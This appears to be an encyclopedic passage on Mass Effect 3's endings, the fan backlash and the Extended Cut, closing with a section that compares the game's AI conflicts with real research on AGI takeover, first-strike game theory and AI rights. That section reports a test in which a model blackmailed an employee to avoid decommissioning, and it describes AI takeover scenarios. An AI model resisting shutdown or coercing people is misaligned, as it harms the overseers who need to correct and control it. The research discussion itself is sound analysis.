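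Saren made a similar promise at the end of the first game, after Sovereign had filled his body with implants. He described himself as the future of organic life, a union of flesh and steel with the strengths of both and the weaknesses of neither. The Catalyst uses much the same language when it calls Synthesis "the final evolution of all life". *Transcriptions of in-game Mass Effect Trilogy Conversations* lists Saren's conversations as crucial to understanding both indoctrination and Synthesis.

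Saren's union was a form of control, because the implants strengthened Sovereign's hold on him. According to Gamer Guides, Shepard can talk him into breaking free, and he then shoots himself, much as the Illusive Man does two games later. A player who remembers Saren has good reason to be suspicious when the Reapers' controller makes the same offer. The epilogue, which Shepard can't see before choosing, suggests that Synthesis is different. People keep separate lives and attachments, and Kasumi, one of Shepard's former companions, can bond with an AI version of her dead partner.

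Sharing the same makeup has never prevented conflict in Mass Effect. The quarian government killed its own citizens, the heretics planned to use a virus on other geth, and Cerberus fought the Alliance, though both are human. The zha joined themselves to AIs, and the Reapers turned them into weapons. The Catalyst also doesn't say what would stop somebody from building a purely synthetic mind the year after Synthesis.

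A better argument for Synthesis is that it would stop machines from surpassing organics, which the Catalyst thinks causes the conflict. No other ending responds so directly to the Catalyst's theory. The mutual understanding Synthesis brings might also let peoples make peace without an outsider like Shepard. But people can understand their enemies very well and still fight them over territory.

The player essay in Rock Paper Shotgun's *What's Right With Mass Effect 3's Ending* gives a different reason for choosing Synthesis, which is that the writer had watched the geth develop over three games. But the geth are at least as good an argument for leaving everyone as they are, since they could make peace with the quarians without merging with them.

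Posthumanists, who question whether a fixed boundary separates humans from everything else, have found more to like in this ending. *Posthuman = Postgender?* (2014), an essay in the German journal *Paidia*, distinguishes two meanings of "posthuman". In popular culture, the posthuman is usually a person with a technologically improved body and an unchanged human mind. Theoretical posthumanism denies that humans have a fixed essence and tries to get rid of oppositions like human and non-human. The essay regards Synthesis as a radical example of the theory because the ending dissolves the opposition between self and Other. It criticises the ending's visuals, however, because people gain new eye colours and circuit lines on their skin but otherwise look the same.

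The Catalyst's words fit the popular idea better. It says technology will perfect organics, as if their present bodies were faulty, and the unchanged figures in the epilogue also suggest an upgrade.

Input rejects Synthesis altogether, calling it genetic assimilation and "morally identical" to the work of the Reapers. This goes too far, because the Reapers dissolve their victims and Synthesis leaves people alive. But the criticism exposes a weakness in the posthumanist defence. If respect for the Other includes letting others stay different, a change that nobody can decline is hard to reconcile with it. Legion had warned Shepard against treating every species like one's own.

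### Refusal

The Extended Cut of *Mass Effect 3* lets Shepard reject all three options, either in conversation or by shooting at the Catalyst. Shepard describes the fight as one for "the right to choose our own fate" and promises to die free. The Catalyst answers, "So be it. The cycle continues." The Reapers then win the war and complete the harvest.

Liara has prepared for this by placing time capsules on several planets, with blueprints of the Crucible and information about the Reapers and the cultures they destroyed. Roughly 50,000 years later, an adult of another species tells a child that Shepard's people fought a terrible war "so we wouldn't have to". The adult credits the archives for their peace but does not say how they escaped the Reapers. If they built and fired the Crucible, somebody in their cycle made the kind of choice that Shepard refused. Liara's recording may not have prepared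 them for that choice, because she says only that the Crucible "didn't work" and doesn't mention that Shepard declined to use it.

Refusal causes the most deaths of the four endings. The geth and EDI die, as they would in Destroy, and so do the advanced organic civilizations that a well-prepared Shepard could have saved.

Shepard might refuse because the Catalyst could be lying. That would be sensible if the allies could beat the Reapers by conventional means, but Hackett and Vendetta had both said they could not. A suspicious Shepard could still choose Destroy, which is what the allies built the Crucible for.

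Someone could also hold that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a traveller called Jim who finds a captain about to have twenty prisoners shot. If Jim shoots one of them, the captain will free the rest. Williams thought that Jim should probably accept, but objected to moral theories that make the answer obvious, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Destroy puts Shepard in a similar position, with the geth in place of the one prisoner. But the prisoners beg Jim to accept, and the geth make no such plea to Shepard, so Destroy is harder to justify than Jim's shot.

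But that argument applies only to Destroy. To reject all three options, Shepard must also believe that nobody may rule the galaxy or alter everyone in it, even to prevent a harvest. The gaming blog The Alexandrian shows how a player might come to hold all these views. The blogger had emphasized throughout the game that wiping out a species is wrong, that free will matters, and that organics and synthetics can work together. At the end, he had to kill a species he had just saved, take away the Reapers' free will, or change everyone without their permission.

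But by refusing, Shepard also decides for everyone. Shepard claims to defend people's right to choose their fate, yet condemns people who came to Earth to survive. Some of them might have preferred life under a benevolent Reaper fleet. Open Letters Monthly's *Choices at the Event Horizon* quotes Kaidan Alenko, one of Shepard's crew, who says that how a thing happens matters later, "when you have to live with yourself". That doesn't apply to a refusal, because Shepard and almost everyone Shepard knows die.

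Rejecting every offer is much harder to defend because Shepard has no assurance that a better one is likely to follow, or that the people who would die for that choice have agreed to it. The later cycle benefits from Liara's capsules, but Shepard cannot count on that, since earlier cycles also passed on what they knew and their successors still lost.

Rock Paper Shotgun suggests that the options may be bad on purpose, because they come from a godlike power that has lost its way. On that view, refusing them ought to be admirable, but the game treats refusal mostly as a failure. Fextralife notes that refusal does not unlock the achievements for finishing the story. Spankminister, a reader of Perich's essay, complains that BioWare gave refusal no narrative weight and that the game just ends with "I told you so."

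### What the writers intended and what players chose

Hepler says the developers wanted "a really big decision that affects the whole galaxy". Yussef Cole, in Unwinnable's *The Mass Effect Issue*, thinks the endings force players to give up a heroic power fantasy and make way for a new society. Cross considers them the most toxic power fantasy of all, because one person decides whether whole species live and no one can challenge the decision. Shepard does lose nearly everything, as Cole says, but first gains more power over other people's lives than at any earlier point in the series.

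The game treats the options slightly less equally than Hepler's remark suggests. Synthesis requires a higher score than Destroy or Control, and the Catalyst praises it most. But the very highest scores add a hint that Shepard is alive, and only in the Destroy ending. A player who has gathered every possible ally therefore gets mixed signals about which ending is the reward.

BioWare left the final choice out of the player statistics it released in July 2021, as Kotaku Australia noted at the time, but published figures for it that November. *Player Choices in Mass Effect* (Dygas, 2021) reports the results for the *Legendary Edition*.

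| Ending | Share of players |
|---|---|
| Destroy | 45% |
| Synthesis | 30% |
| Control | 17% |
| Refusal | 8% |

AIPT reported that 80% of players made peace on Rannoch. If both sets of figures describe the same players, at least 25% made peace and then killed the geth, since 80% and 45% add up to 125%. The overlap could be smaller if the two groups differed, and BioWare did not explain how it counted players.

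The figures are a poor guide to moral opinion. Some players with low scores could only choose Destroy, and others probably chose it so that Shepard might live. Some refusals may have come from people who shot at the Catalyst to see what would happen. Still, Control was surprisingly unpopular. The game colours it blue, like Paragon choices, and colours Destroy red, like Renegade ones, but players who usually preferred Paragon replies chose Destroy far more often.

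The cancelled sequel would not have declared any ending the true one. GamesRadar+'s *Mass Effect Universe would "clean up" Mass Effect 3's endings* quotes Catherynne Valente, a novelist who worked on the game, who said she spent a long time on the problem and did not want to "privilege any one kind of player over another". In the leaked plan, the Reapers that survived Control were outdated technology, and the geth were one of three powers in a cold war. Kenneth Shepard expected that many geth would have died in the Destroy version, implying that some would have survived. EA, the publisher, cancelled the game before it could establish this, so Destroy still kills all the geth in the published story.

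## The backlash against the ending

The original ending gave players no way to refuse the Catalyst's offer and showed far less of what followed than the current version does. *Mass Effect 3* came out on 6 March 2012 to very good reviews. Within two days, a player had started a poll on BioWare's forum about what to do about the endings, and by the middle of the month players had organized a campaign to change them.

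### From release to the Extended Cut

The campaign called itself Retake Mass Effect and asked BioWare for a better ending. Its supporters raised about $80,000 in less than two weeks for Child's Play, a charity that buys toys and games for children in hospital. The drive then stopped because Child's Play did not want to be used to draw attention to a dispute about a game. Fans also sent BioWare about 400 cupcakes that had red, blue or green icing but all tasted the same, as a joke about how alike the endings were. BioWare gave the cupcakes to charity.

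Other players said BioWare had misled its customers. In mid-March, a fan who called himself El Spiko complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that the game did not deliver what the company had promised. In April, the Better Business Bureau, a private American organization that handles consumer complaints but has no legal powers, largely agreed. Marjorie Stephens, its director of marketplace services, argued that BioWare had falsely advertised the game by telling players that their decisions would completely shape the outcome.

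The UK's Advertising Standards Authority reached the opposite conclusion in June. It accepted that the endings had disappointed people but found them different enough that the advertising was not misleading enough to call for action. This seems the fairer reading, because writers have to prepare every outcome in advance and no player can shape one "completely". A claim that Casey Hudson, the series director, made before release is harder to defend. He told the magazine *Game Informer* that players would not be able to say they had got ending A, B or C, but they could describe the endings in almost exactly that way.

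Hudson defended the ending at first. By 16 March, he and Chris Priestly, who managed BioWare's relations with fans, were assuring players that the team was listening. Five days later the studio's co-founder, Ray Muzyka, wrote that BioWare would address the criticism and give details in April. On 5 April the studio announced a free expansion, the Extended Cut, and released it for most platforms on 26 June, sixteen weeks after the game. Between the two releases, readers of the website Consumerist voted EA, the game's publisher, the worst company in America, and they did so again in 2013. Commentators have named the ending as one cause, though players had other grievances against EA.

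### What players objected to

The campaign combined several complaints, and the Extended Cut answered some much better than others.

| Complaint | The March release | What the Extended Cut changed |
|---|---|---|
| Past choices did not count | They affected the finale mostly through the strength score | Epilogues reflect many earlier choices, but the main options are the same |
| The endings looked alike | Similar scenes in red, blue or green | Each option has its own narrated epilogue |
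| There was little closure | The story stops soon after the Crucible fires | Players see what happened to companions, species and worlds |
| The plot had holes | All the relays blow up, and Shepard's crew flees without explanation | The relays can be repaired, and new scenes explain the crew's escape |
| The theme was reversed | The Catalyst says machines always rebel | The Catalyst explains itself at greater length and keeps its claim |

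The first two complaints are easy to confuse, but three endings could look very different and still ignore everything a player had done, or look alike while reflecting different histories. Jay Turner, who wrote for the second and third games, told TheGamer that he was fairly content when he first finished the game, but became upset when he replayed it and realized that his decisions "only really changed the color of the explosions". Someone who played once might never notice this, but within days anyone could watch all three endings online.

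Dorian Kieken, the development director on the second and third games, thinks players failed to appreciate that the whole of *Mass Effect 3* was the ending. This is a good answer to the claim that past choices did not matter at all, since those choices can decide whether the quarians and the geth both survive. It works less well for players who made peace between the two and then found that the only sure way to get rid of the Reapers would also kill the geth. They could save the geth only by accepting an offer from the enemy.

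Neil Pollner, a senior writer on the third game, doubts that any ending could have satisfied players after so many branching decisions. The critic Tom Bissell made a similar point in a 2012 radio interview published by WNYC Studios, noting that the writers had to keep track of hundreds of possible versions. They are probably right that BioWare could not have written a separate ending for each. But most players would have settled for less, and within a few months the studio acknowledged many more of their choices, largely with still pictures and narration.

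The plot hole about the relays was the most serious because it changed what the endings meant. One exploding relay had already killed the batarian colonists nearby. If every relay exploded in the same way, Shepard had wiped out much of the galaxy whatever the player chose. The Extended Cut removed that interpretation. It also added a scene in which the *Normandy* picks up Shepard's companions during the last battle, to explain how they got from the fighting in London to a ship in flight.

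The Extended Cut did least for players who disliked the theme, since Shepard still cannot mention the peace on Rannoch.

Reviewers of the expansion disagreed. Joe Juba of *Game Informer* called it a "substantial improvement", whereas Paul Tassi of *Forbes* thought it was "too little, far too late". El Spiko, who had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, was satisfied with the expansion.

### How BioWare arrived at the ending

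In 2021, several developers told TheGamer how the studio had settled on the ending. They were recalling events from about ten years earlier, after a famous failure, so some may have remembered their doubts as stronger than they were. Turner admits it would be easy to say he had known all along.

Patrick Moran, a senior gameplay designer, says that many people on the team objected to the ending before release. After reading a plot outline, he felt that past decisions no longer mattered and sent an email challenging the ending, but nobody replied. He compares the *Mass Effect* team to a navy ship, with strict reporting lines and people following orders, and the team behind BioWare's fantasy series *Dragon Age* to a pirate ship. Pollner says that most of the team did not know how the game would end and that the leaders had not decided early on. Turner had already moved to another EA studio and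 heard about the ending from a friend.

Hepler gives the most specific account of who approved it. He told TheGamer that the lead writer, the lead gameplay designer and the executive producer embraced the idea from the start and approved the three options before he had finished writing an alternative. Hepler thinks the choice itself works, but he found much of the fans' criticism legitimate and felt better about the team after the Extended Cut.

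In March 2012, a forum post attributed to one of the game's writers alleged that Hudson and Mac Walters, the lead writer, had written the finale by themselves and kept it from the other writers' usual review. The story is well known, but nobody has confirmed who wrote the post or whether its claim is true. The named developers support part of it, describing a small group of leaders who made the decision and at least one objection that went unanswered. But Hepler described a group of three, and he was talking about who backed the idea, not who wrote the scene.

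A wider review of the ending might have caught the problem with its theme. The people who wrote the geth and EDI knew best what players had learned about machines by then, and the developers' accounts suggest that many of their colleagues learned of the ending too late to change it.

### Endings BioWare discarded

BioWare considered several endings besides the one about dark energy, but few got beyond rough ideas or drawings. One was Drew Karpyshyn's plan to destroy the Reapers by blowing up the relays. In TechRadar's *Mass Effect 3's original ending sounds much better than what we got*, he says the team had not worked out what later games would be about if nobody could travel. TechRadar suggests this version would have left more room for past choices, because the state of each isolated part of the galaxy could have depended on what Shepard had done there.

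The site also cites Dave Wilkinson, a former animation director, who said that an earlier version tied the ending to whether Shepard had been a Paragon or a Renegade. That would have made past behaviour count but taken the last decision away from the player. The earlier version still had three outcomes much like the published ones.

In another scenario, Shepard would find a Reaper queen trapped in the Citadel and decide what to do with her. The concept artist Matt Rhodes drew a version of Shepard who had willingly accepted Reaper technology, as Saren did. An old companion had to confront this Shepard. Artists also drew the Illusive Man as a monster for Shepard to fight at the end.

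Hepler's own idea, taken from Nancy Kress's novel *Probability Moon*, was a weapon based on physics. The Crucible would have sent out a pulse that destroyed anything made of heavy atoms and left carbon-based bodies unharmed. He and another writer, Ann Lemay, chose the metal niobium as the likely cut-off, partly because surgeons use it in implants and it can turn blue, like the husks' glow. The pulse would have killed Reapers and husks but spared civilians at a safe distance from them. Crews aboard warships would have been at risk, and Shepard, whom Cerberus had rebuilt with cybernetics, would have died.

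Hepler never pitched this ending. He also worried that Kress might sue, and he had no time to consult his scientific advisers. The ending might still have killed the geth and EDI, depending on the metals in their hardware. But their deaths would have been a side effect of the physics, and the story would not have needed to explain why created minds rebel.

### The indoctrination theory

Many fans decided that the ending was a hallucination. According to the indoctrination theory, the Reapers have been trying to control Shepard's mind throughout the trilogy, perhaps since the commander touched a Prothean beacon in the first game. Near the end of the third, a blast from Harbinger knocks Shepard down in London. In this theory, everything afterwards happens in Shepard's mind as the Reapers try to complete their takeover. Shepard gives in by choosing Control or Synthesis, but can resist and wake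 up by choosing Destroy.

The theory spread quickly. In a radio interview in spring 2012, Bissell called it the "cool thing" about an ending he otherwise considered "an audacious failure". His interviewer, Brooke Gladstone, thought a dream would be an even worse cop-out.

Its supporters have some good evidence from the games:

- Shepard has spent a lot of time near Reaper technology, including two days unconscious at a base built around a Reaper device.
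- The Catalyst looks like a boy whom Shepard failed to save on Earth and has dreamed about since. Fans think the boy may never have existed.
- The Catalyst offers Shepard much the same things that the Illusive Man and Saren wanted while they were indoctrinated.
- Destroy's red, Renegade colour could be an attempt to put Shepard off.
- The breath in the rubble, which can follow only Destroy, could be Shepard waking up in London.

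The resemblance to Saren and the Illusive Man is the strongest of these, because the writers plainly intended it. However, it shows only that Shepard should distrust the offer, since the Catalyst could be real and still be trying to manipulate Shepard.

Several other points depend on treating weaknesses in the ending as clues. If a scene makes no sense, a supporter can say that dreams don't make sense, so almost nothing in the scene could count against the theory. The theory also leaves the story without an ending, since a Shepard who wakes up in London has not yet beaten the Reapers.

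The Extended Cut made the indoctrination theory harder to believe. It shows the galaxy recovering after Control and Synthesis. It also lets Shepard reject everything the Catalyst offers, which ought to be the surest way to break free of indoctrination, but the Reapers win if Shepard does so.

Hepler told TheGamer that fans had created the theory on their own. The writers made the ending "a little trippy" because Shepard is close to death, but they never held the meetings they would have needed to plant clues throughout the game. "We weren't that smart," he said. He likes the theory and encourages people to write stories and make mods based on it. He also allows that the child's words may have some subconscious power, so he does not rule out that the Catalyst is influencing Shepard.

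Webb reported these remarks in *Mass Effect 3's Indoctrination fan theory is incorrect* and concluded that the supposed clues were coincidences. Hepler's denial is good evidence of what BioWare intended, but players can still, understandably, find the story better under the indoctrination reading. If the Catalyst is a trick, its claim that created minds always rebel is enemy propaganda, and there was never any need to defend the peace on Rannoch against it.

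### Whether players could ask for a new ending

BioWare's decision to revise the ending started a second argument. In *The New Yorker*, Taylor Clark wrote that a mature audience would never ask an artist to change a work's ending, and that the players who did were essentially childish. Bissell, a friend of Clark's, thought the article was partly satirical but agreed with its main point. Game designer Ken Levine said the campaign made him sad, because players who got a new ending would only be disappointed. Others worried that artists would start writing to please the loudest customers.

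Some critics welcomed the revision. Stephen Totilo of Kotaku was glad that BioWare was open to it, and Erik Kain of *Forbes* argued that there is nothing wrong with players being entitled to good games.

Clark's claim about mature audiences is historically doubtful. Readers complained when Arthur Conan Doyle killed Sherlock Holmes, and he eventually brought the detective back, a decision few people now think harmed literature. In a closer precedent from video games, the makers of *Fallout 3* responded to complaints in 2009 by releasing an expansion that let players continue past the game's ending.

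BioWare had been adjusting the trilogy to its audience for years. Kieken confirmed to TheGamer that Garrus, one of Shepard's companions, became a possible romantic partner in the second game because fans had liked him so much in the first. The geth kept a large role for a similar reason. These decisions make it hard for BioWare to argue that its art was beyond players' influence when they were angry about the ending.

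That does not give players a right to a new ending. They could criticize the finale and ask for another, but BioWare was free to refuse. The argument from advertising is stronger in one way, since people who buy something because of a false description have a real grievance. But the usual remedy is a refund, and a court would be unlikely to order a company to rewrite a story.

Bissell objected on more practical grounds that players could never return to the moment before their disappointment and experience a new ending with fresh eyes, so he expected that no revision would please anyone. El Spiko's reaction shows that he was too pessimistic, but the Extended Cut has probably worked best for people who started the trilogy after 2012 and never saw the original ending.

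Some fans' behavior made the argument harder to settle. Katherine Cross recalls in Uncanny Magazine that the reaction included abuse, harassment and threats. She first defended the ending as a flawed but misunderstood work. Her response is understandable, but the threats had no bearing on whether the calmer critics were right.

Two academic works take the players' side of the dispute seriously. In *Hold the line*, Henri Weijo and Jukka Rintamäki (2014) treat the fans as a brand community, a group of people with a shared attachment to a product. They followed the fans' discussions online, a method called netnography, and found that the fans coped with their disappointment together in three overlapping phases: they made it a shared problem, explored what it meant, and responded to the company. This matches the events of that spring fairly well, and the indoctrination theory could be part of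 the second phase. The method works well for studying how committed fans organized, but it can't measure how many players disliked the ending, because most people who finish a game never post about it.

*In Transmedia Res* (Blomquist, 2023), a University of Alberta doctoral thesis, is a close reading of 27 *Mass Effect* stories across games, novels, comics, films and apps. It argues that players piece these stories together like a puzzle. Fans also build their own encyclopedias, which challenge BioWare's control over what counts as part of the story. Blomquist concludes that players' agency is better understood as a personal connection to a fictional world, and a responsibility for it, than as a promise of mastery. On this view, players had a stake in the ending because they had helped put the story together, but this did not entitle them to the ending they wanted. The thesis interprets the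 works and does not measure what players in 2012 thought.

### Later views and fan-made endings

Opinion of the ending has softened since 2012 but is still not favourable. James Davenport of PC Gamer thinks the ending received far too much criticism, and that this criticism distracts people from the rest of a very good game. In 2018, Lucy O'Brien of IGN argued that the Retake Mass Effect campaign had helped change how players influence developers. BioWare's staff hoped that the 2021 remaster would lead people to reconsider the ending as part of the whole trilogy.

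Two critics who replayed the games in 2020 disagreed about the ending. Kenneth Shepard, then at the website Fanbyte, praised it for refusing players a solution without sacrifice, arguing that a Reaper invasion ought to require painful compromises. Cross had once agreed, but after her replay she decided that *Mass Effect* had always been about achieving the best possible outcome. The player stops wars and saves whole species, and nearly every crisis has at least one decent option.

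Cross concedes that this is unrealistic, but she sees it as the pleasure the series offers. A story can criticize that kind of fantasy if it sets up the criticism from the start, but she thinks *Mass Effect* tried to do so only in its last minutes. Her account explains the anger better than Kenneth Shepard's does. Players had accepted painful losses earlier in the same game, including that of Mordin Solus, who gives his life to cure the genophage. His death completes his story, whereas the geth die in the Destroy ending just after their story has reached a hopeful end.

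Some fans made mods to change the ending. By November 2012, the modder MrFob had released the *Mass Effect 3 Happy Ending Mod*, which removes the Catalyst and reunites Shepard with the crew. A later mod by Audemus, updated for the remaster in 2022, makes Destroy the only ending and removes its harmful side effects, so the Reapers die while EDI and the geth live. It also moves the Catalyst's explanation of the harvest into the codex. Another mod, *Priority: Earth Overhaul*, expands the final battle and lets the player fight alongside the geth.

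These mods remove the dilemma that Hepler and Kenneth Shepard value. They also undo the thematic reversal more completely than the Extended Cut did. In Audemus's version, the player can stop the Reapers without sacrificing the geth, and can read about the claim that machines always rebel and ignore it.

### The game that would have followed

For years, players expected BioWare's next game to reveal which ending was canon. The studio announced the game in December 2020. Before it was cancelled, GamesRadar+ reported in its article *Mass Effect 5* that the developers were thinking hard about debates over which events should count.

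No game will now settle the question, because BioWare (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that it was closing after more than thirty years and ending early development on the next *Mass Effect*. Ortutay (2026) reports that EA was laying off 400 people, about 50 of them at BioWare. EA had recently completed a $55 billion sale to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund and two investment firms.

Former developers have since said that they meant to accommodate every ending. Romain Toutain, the technical director, gave the most detail in a French livestream that a fan subtitled. According to Daniels (2026) of GamingBolt, he said that the working title, *Mass Effect: Universe*, referred partly to parallel universes. He said players could have combined their saved games to "almost generate timelines", and the game would have taken all the earlier choices into account, though he warned that he was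 simplifying. This could have worked alongside the 600-year gap described in the earlier leak, but nobody outside the studio has seen how.

Catherynne Valente worked on the story for more than three years. *Mass Effect Next* (Uhrig, 2026) quotes her on why the endings were so difficult. A solution had to work with current technology, win senior managers' approval and leave room for a new plot. She says this was one reason *Andromeda* was set in another galaxy. She believes the team had reached a good position, but no longer thinks anything could fully satisfy players so attached to their own choices.

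In Kenneth Shepard's interview *BioWare Writer Reflects On Mass Effect And Dragon Age's Series-Spanning Choices* (2026), Trick Weekes, who wrote the geth story in the third game, calls carrying choices from one game to the next "a deal with the devil". Valente answered fans' questions in support of Save Mass Effect, a campaign to revive the studio or the series. GamesRadar+'s *Original Mass Effect director is "optimistic" the series will return* reports Hudson's optimism, but EA has not announced a new game.

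## How the trilogy compares with arguments about real AI

Researchers argue about claims like the Catalyst's for real machines. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two ways that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human abilities, might destroy humanity. It could carry out its assigned objective in a way nobody anticipated, or it could come to see humans as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. Totschnig complains that the best-known writers on AI risk have concentrated on the first danger and neglected the second. Mass Effect has both. The Catalyst carries out an assigned objective disastrously, and the geth and the quarians fight because they threaten each other's existence.

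### A machine that follows its instructions

Researchers call the Catalyst's kind of failure goal misspecification, meaning that a system pursues an objective that differs from what its makers want. The system looks for the actions that best achieve its objective and gives no weight to anything the objective leaves out. The Leviathans' mandate failed in this way because it left out their need for living subjects. A weak system may never find a harmful way to succeed, so the fault can stay hidden until the system becomes more capable. A system can fail this way without hating anyone or wanting freedom. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of this danger in 1960.

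*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario that ends much like a Reaper harvest, though its AI systems, unlike the Reapers, do not claim to be preserving anyone. Two AGI systems designed to run companies announce that they are the new government. Some people accept them, others resist, and much of humanity dies in the war. The systems then build a robot economy that needs no humans, "in keeping with their original purpose of running companies", and eventually harvest the biosphere, including the surviving humans, as material and fuel for new carbon-based AI.

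The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to stay subservient, however intelligent it becomes, because humans set its goals. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) cites this as one of three common reasons for hope. The Leviathans gave the Catalyst its goal and still lost control of it, which illustrates a gap in the argument. LeCun could reply that people can correct a badly chosen goal, but they can do so only if the machine does not stop them.

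The Leviathans gave their machine a mandate in words, and better wording might have saved them. Modern developers are likely to make a different mistake, because they train a system on examples and rewards and cannot simply write a goal into it. The philosopher Simon Goldstein says in HKU Bulletin's *Does AI Have a Mind?* that the hope of perfect control is naive because "all of the training methods are indirect". Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, and they consider it very likely that such AI would pursue the wrong goals. If they are right, wording the mandate carefully would not be enough.

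### When each side fears a first strike

The geth war is closer to what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side does best by keeping the peace as long as it expects the other to do the same. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) applies this game to AGI. In its model, the human authorities can trust the machine or try to shut it down first, and the machine can stay peaceful or try to seize control.

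The numbers below are invented to show how this works. Higher numbers are better.

| | Machines wait | Machines strike |
|---|---|---|
| **Makers wait** | 10 for each | Makers 0, machines 8 |
| **Makers strike** | Makers 8, machines 0 | 4 for each |

Peace is the best outcome for both sides. If the makers are sure the machines will wait, they should wait too, since that gives them 10 instead of 8. If they are sure the machines will strike, they should strike, since that gives them 4 instead of 0. The machines face the same choice. Peace and war are therefore both equilibria, meaning neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone.

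Usually neither side is sure. Let *p* be the probability, in the makers' opinion, that the machines will strike. The makers can then expect:

- from waiting: 10(1 − *p*) + 0*p* = 10 − 10*p*
- from striking: 8(1 − *p*) + 4*p* = 8 − 4*p*

Waiting and striking are worth the same when *p* is one third. Makers who put the danger at 20% should wait, since waiting is worth 8 and striking 7.2. At 50%, they should strike, since waiting is worth 5 and striking 6. They would attack even though they want peace and think the machines are as likely as not to be peaceful. If the machines know that the makers put the danger at 50%, they should expect an attack, which gives them a reason to strike first. The economist Thomas Schelling described the same problem of mutual fear with the example of an armed householder and an armed burglar who surprise each other at night, though neither wants to shoot.

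The game-theoretic model fits the quarians' side of the Morning War better than the geth's, since many geth let their owners dismantle them. By the 2180s it fits both sides, because the quarians were testing weapons on geth and Legion expected an attack. On Rannoch, Shepard cannot change what either side would gain or lose, but can persuade the quarians to hold their fire by lowering their estimate of *p*, the probability that the geth will attack.

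### Why the two sides might fail to make a deal

Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses a bargaining model that political scientists developed for wars between states. War destroys things both sides value, so there is normally a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. The model is meant to explain what stops them from reaching it.

Suppose two sides dispute territory worth 100, one has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the stronger side and 40 − 10 = 30 to the weaker. Together they need only 80 out of 100, so many divisions would satisfy both. But if the weaker side wrongly believes its chance is 70%, it will demand at least 70 − 10 = 60. Together they then need 110, so no division can satisfy both.

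Goldstein calls such mistakes information failures and thinks they are especially likely between humans and AI. People find it hard to measure what an AI can do or to interpret what happens inside it, and humans and AI may analyse the same information differently. The quarians made a mistake of this kind when they underestimated the geth network.

The other obstacle is the commitment problem, which also threatens the truce on Rannoch. Goldstein expects it to be severe if AI capabilities rise suddenly, because a machine may not keep a promise it made when it was weaker. Legion's upload is an extreme example of such a rise. Goldstein adds that humans and AIs may lack focal points, which are obvious places to draw a line, such as a river that two armies both treat as a border.

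His remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they improve, AI designed to resemble humans, and a role for AI in democratic institutions. The trilogy gives some reason for caution about two of these. The quarians limited each geth, but the geth got past the limit by linking up. The Reaper code makes the geth more like humans, which Legion's original writer had wanted to avoid.

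### Legal rights as a way to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from a more pessimistic game. They argue that without new laws, humans and AGIs with conflicting goals would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by destroying or permanently disempowering the other, no matter what the other does. The table above becomes a prisoner's dilemma if peace is worth only 6 to each side. Striking is then better whether the opponent is peaceful (8 against 6) or hostile (4 against 0), so trust no longer helps.

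They propose making peace more valuable by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as the law already allows corporations to do. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades over a long period, and either side would lose the income from them if it attacked. The argument resembles the theory that countries that trade heavily have less reason to fight.

| Value of peace to each side | When striking is the better choice |
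|---|---|
| 6 | Always |
| 10 | If the chance of being attacked is above 1/3 |
| 14 | If the chance of being attacked is above 3/5 |

*AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the protection many countries give animals, would have little effect. In the paper's game-theoretic model, such a right gives humans no benefit that they would lose by violating it. Salib and Goldstein base their proposal on human safety rather than the welfare of AIs, so even someone certain that the geth had no souls could accept it.

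Giving AIs property also allows milder punishments. In HKU Bulletin, Goldstein says that property gives AIs "skin in the game", and according to the article, a court could take some of an AI's property without destroying the AI. The quarian government had no penalty short of termination for geth that disobeyed. If the geth had owned property, the government could have confiscated some of it instead.

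The central worry of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* is that trade may stop protecting humans once AI no longer needs them. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that people keep their bargaining power while they are indispensable for creating value. If machines do every job better and control enough resources, that power could disappear. In game-theoretic terms, if the machines become so strong that attacking is worth 16 to them whatever humans do, peace worth 14 no longer restrains them. Tali makes much the same argument in the first *Mass Effect* when she says that synthetics gain nothing from trade with organics.

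Rights could even make this worse, because an AI that is allowed to own property can use it to become stronger. Rights also depend on courts that can enforce a judgement against the AI. The proposal therefore looks most useful while the two sides are fairly equal in power, which might not be for long. It could still be valuable if it gave people time to find something more durable.

The geth seem to keep the peace on Rannoch because they care about their makers. Trade plays only a small part, because the geth help the quarians resettle the planet but get little that they obviously need in return. Such care is another of the three hopes in the paper on mutualism, and it depends on what a machine values, which no contract can guarantee.

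### Where the fiction misleads

The law in Mass Effect treats self-awareness as the point at which software becomes dangerous, and the geth war begins soon after the geth become conscious. Most arguments about real AI do not depend on consciousness. Salib and Goldstein define AGI by its ability to pursue high-level goals independently through long-term plans, which a system might do without experiencing anything. A government that judged danger by whether a machine asks about its soul could miss a dangerous system or panic about a harmless chatbot.

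The geth and EDI also have motives that a human audience can recognize, such as loyalty and a wish to live. A real system might resist shutdown for a more mundane reason. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, reproduces the reasoning of a model that chose blackmail in a fictional test. Its goal was to serve American interests, and it reasoned that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". It then decided to threaten to reveal an employee's affair. The model resisted shutdown, as the geth did, but it did so to keep pursuing an assigned goal, as the Catalyst does.

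The games mostly show harm from AI as sudden war, but some researchers worry more about other kinds. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power that superhuman AI would give to anyone, including easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not the AI gets out of control. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, thinks that AI agents are still too unreliable for a takeover. He worries more about what happens as people rebuild human work around AI to make the AI reliable. Shepard could not defeat either danger in battle. War is still possible, and Skorburg says that the gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably will eventually close.

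### The evidence in late 2026

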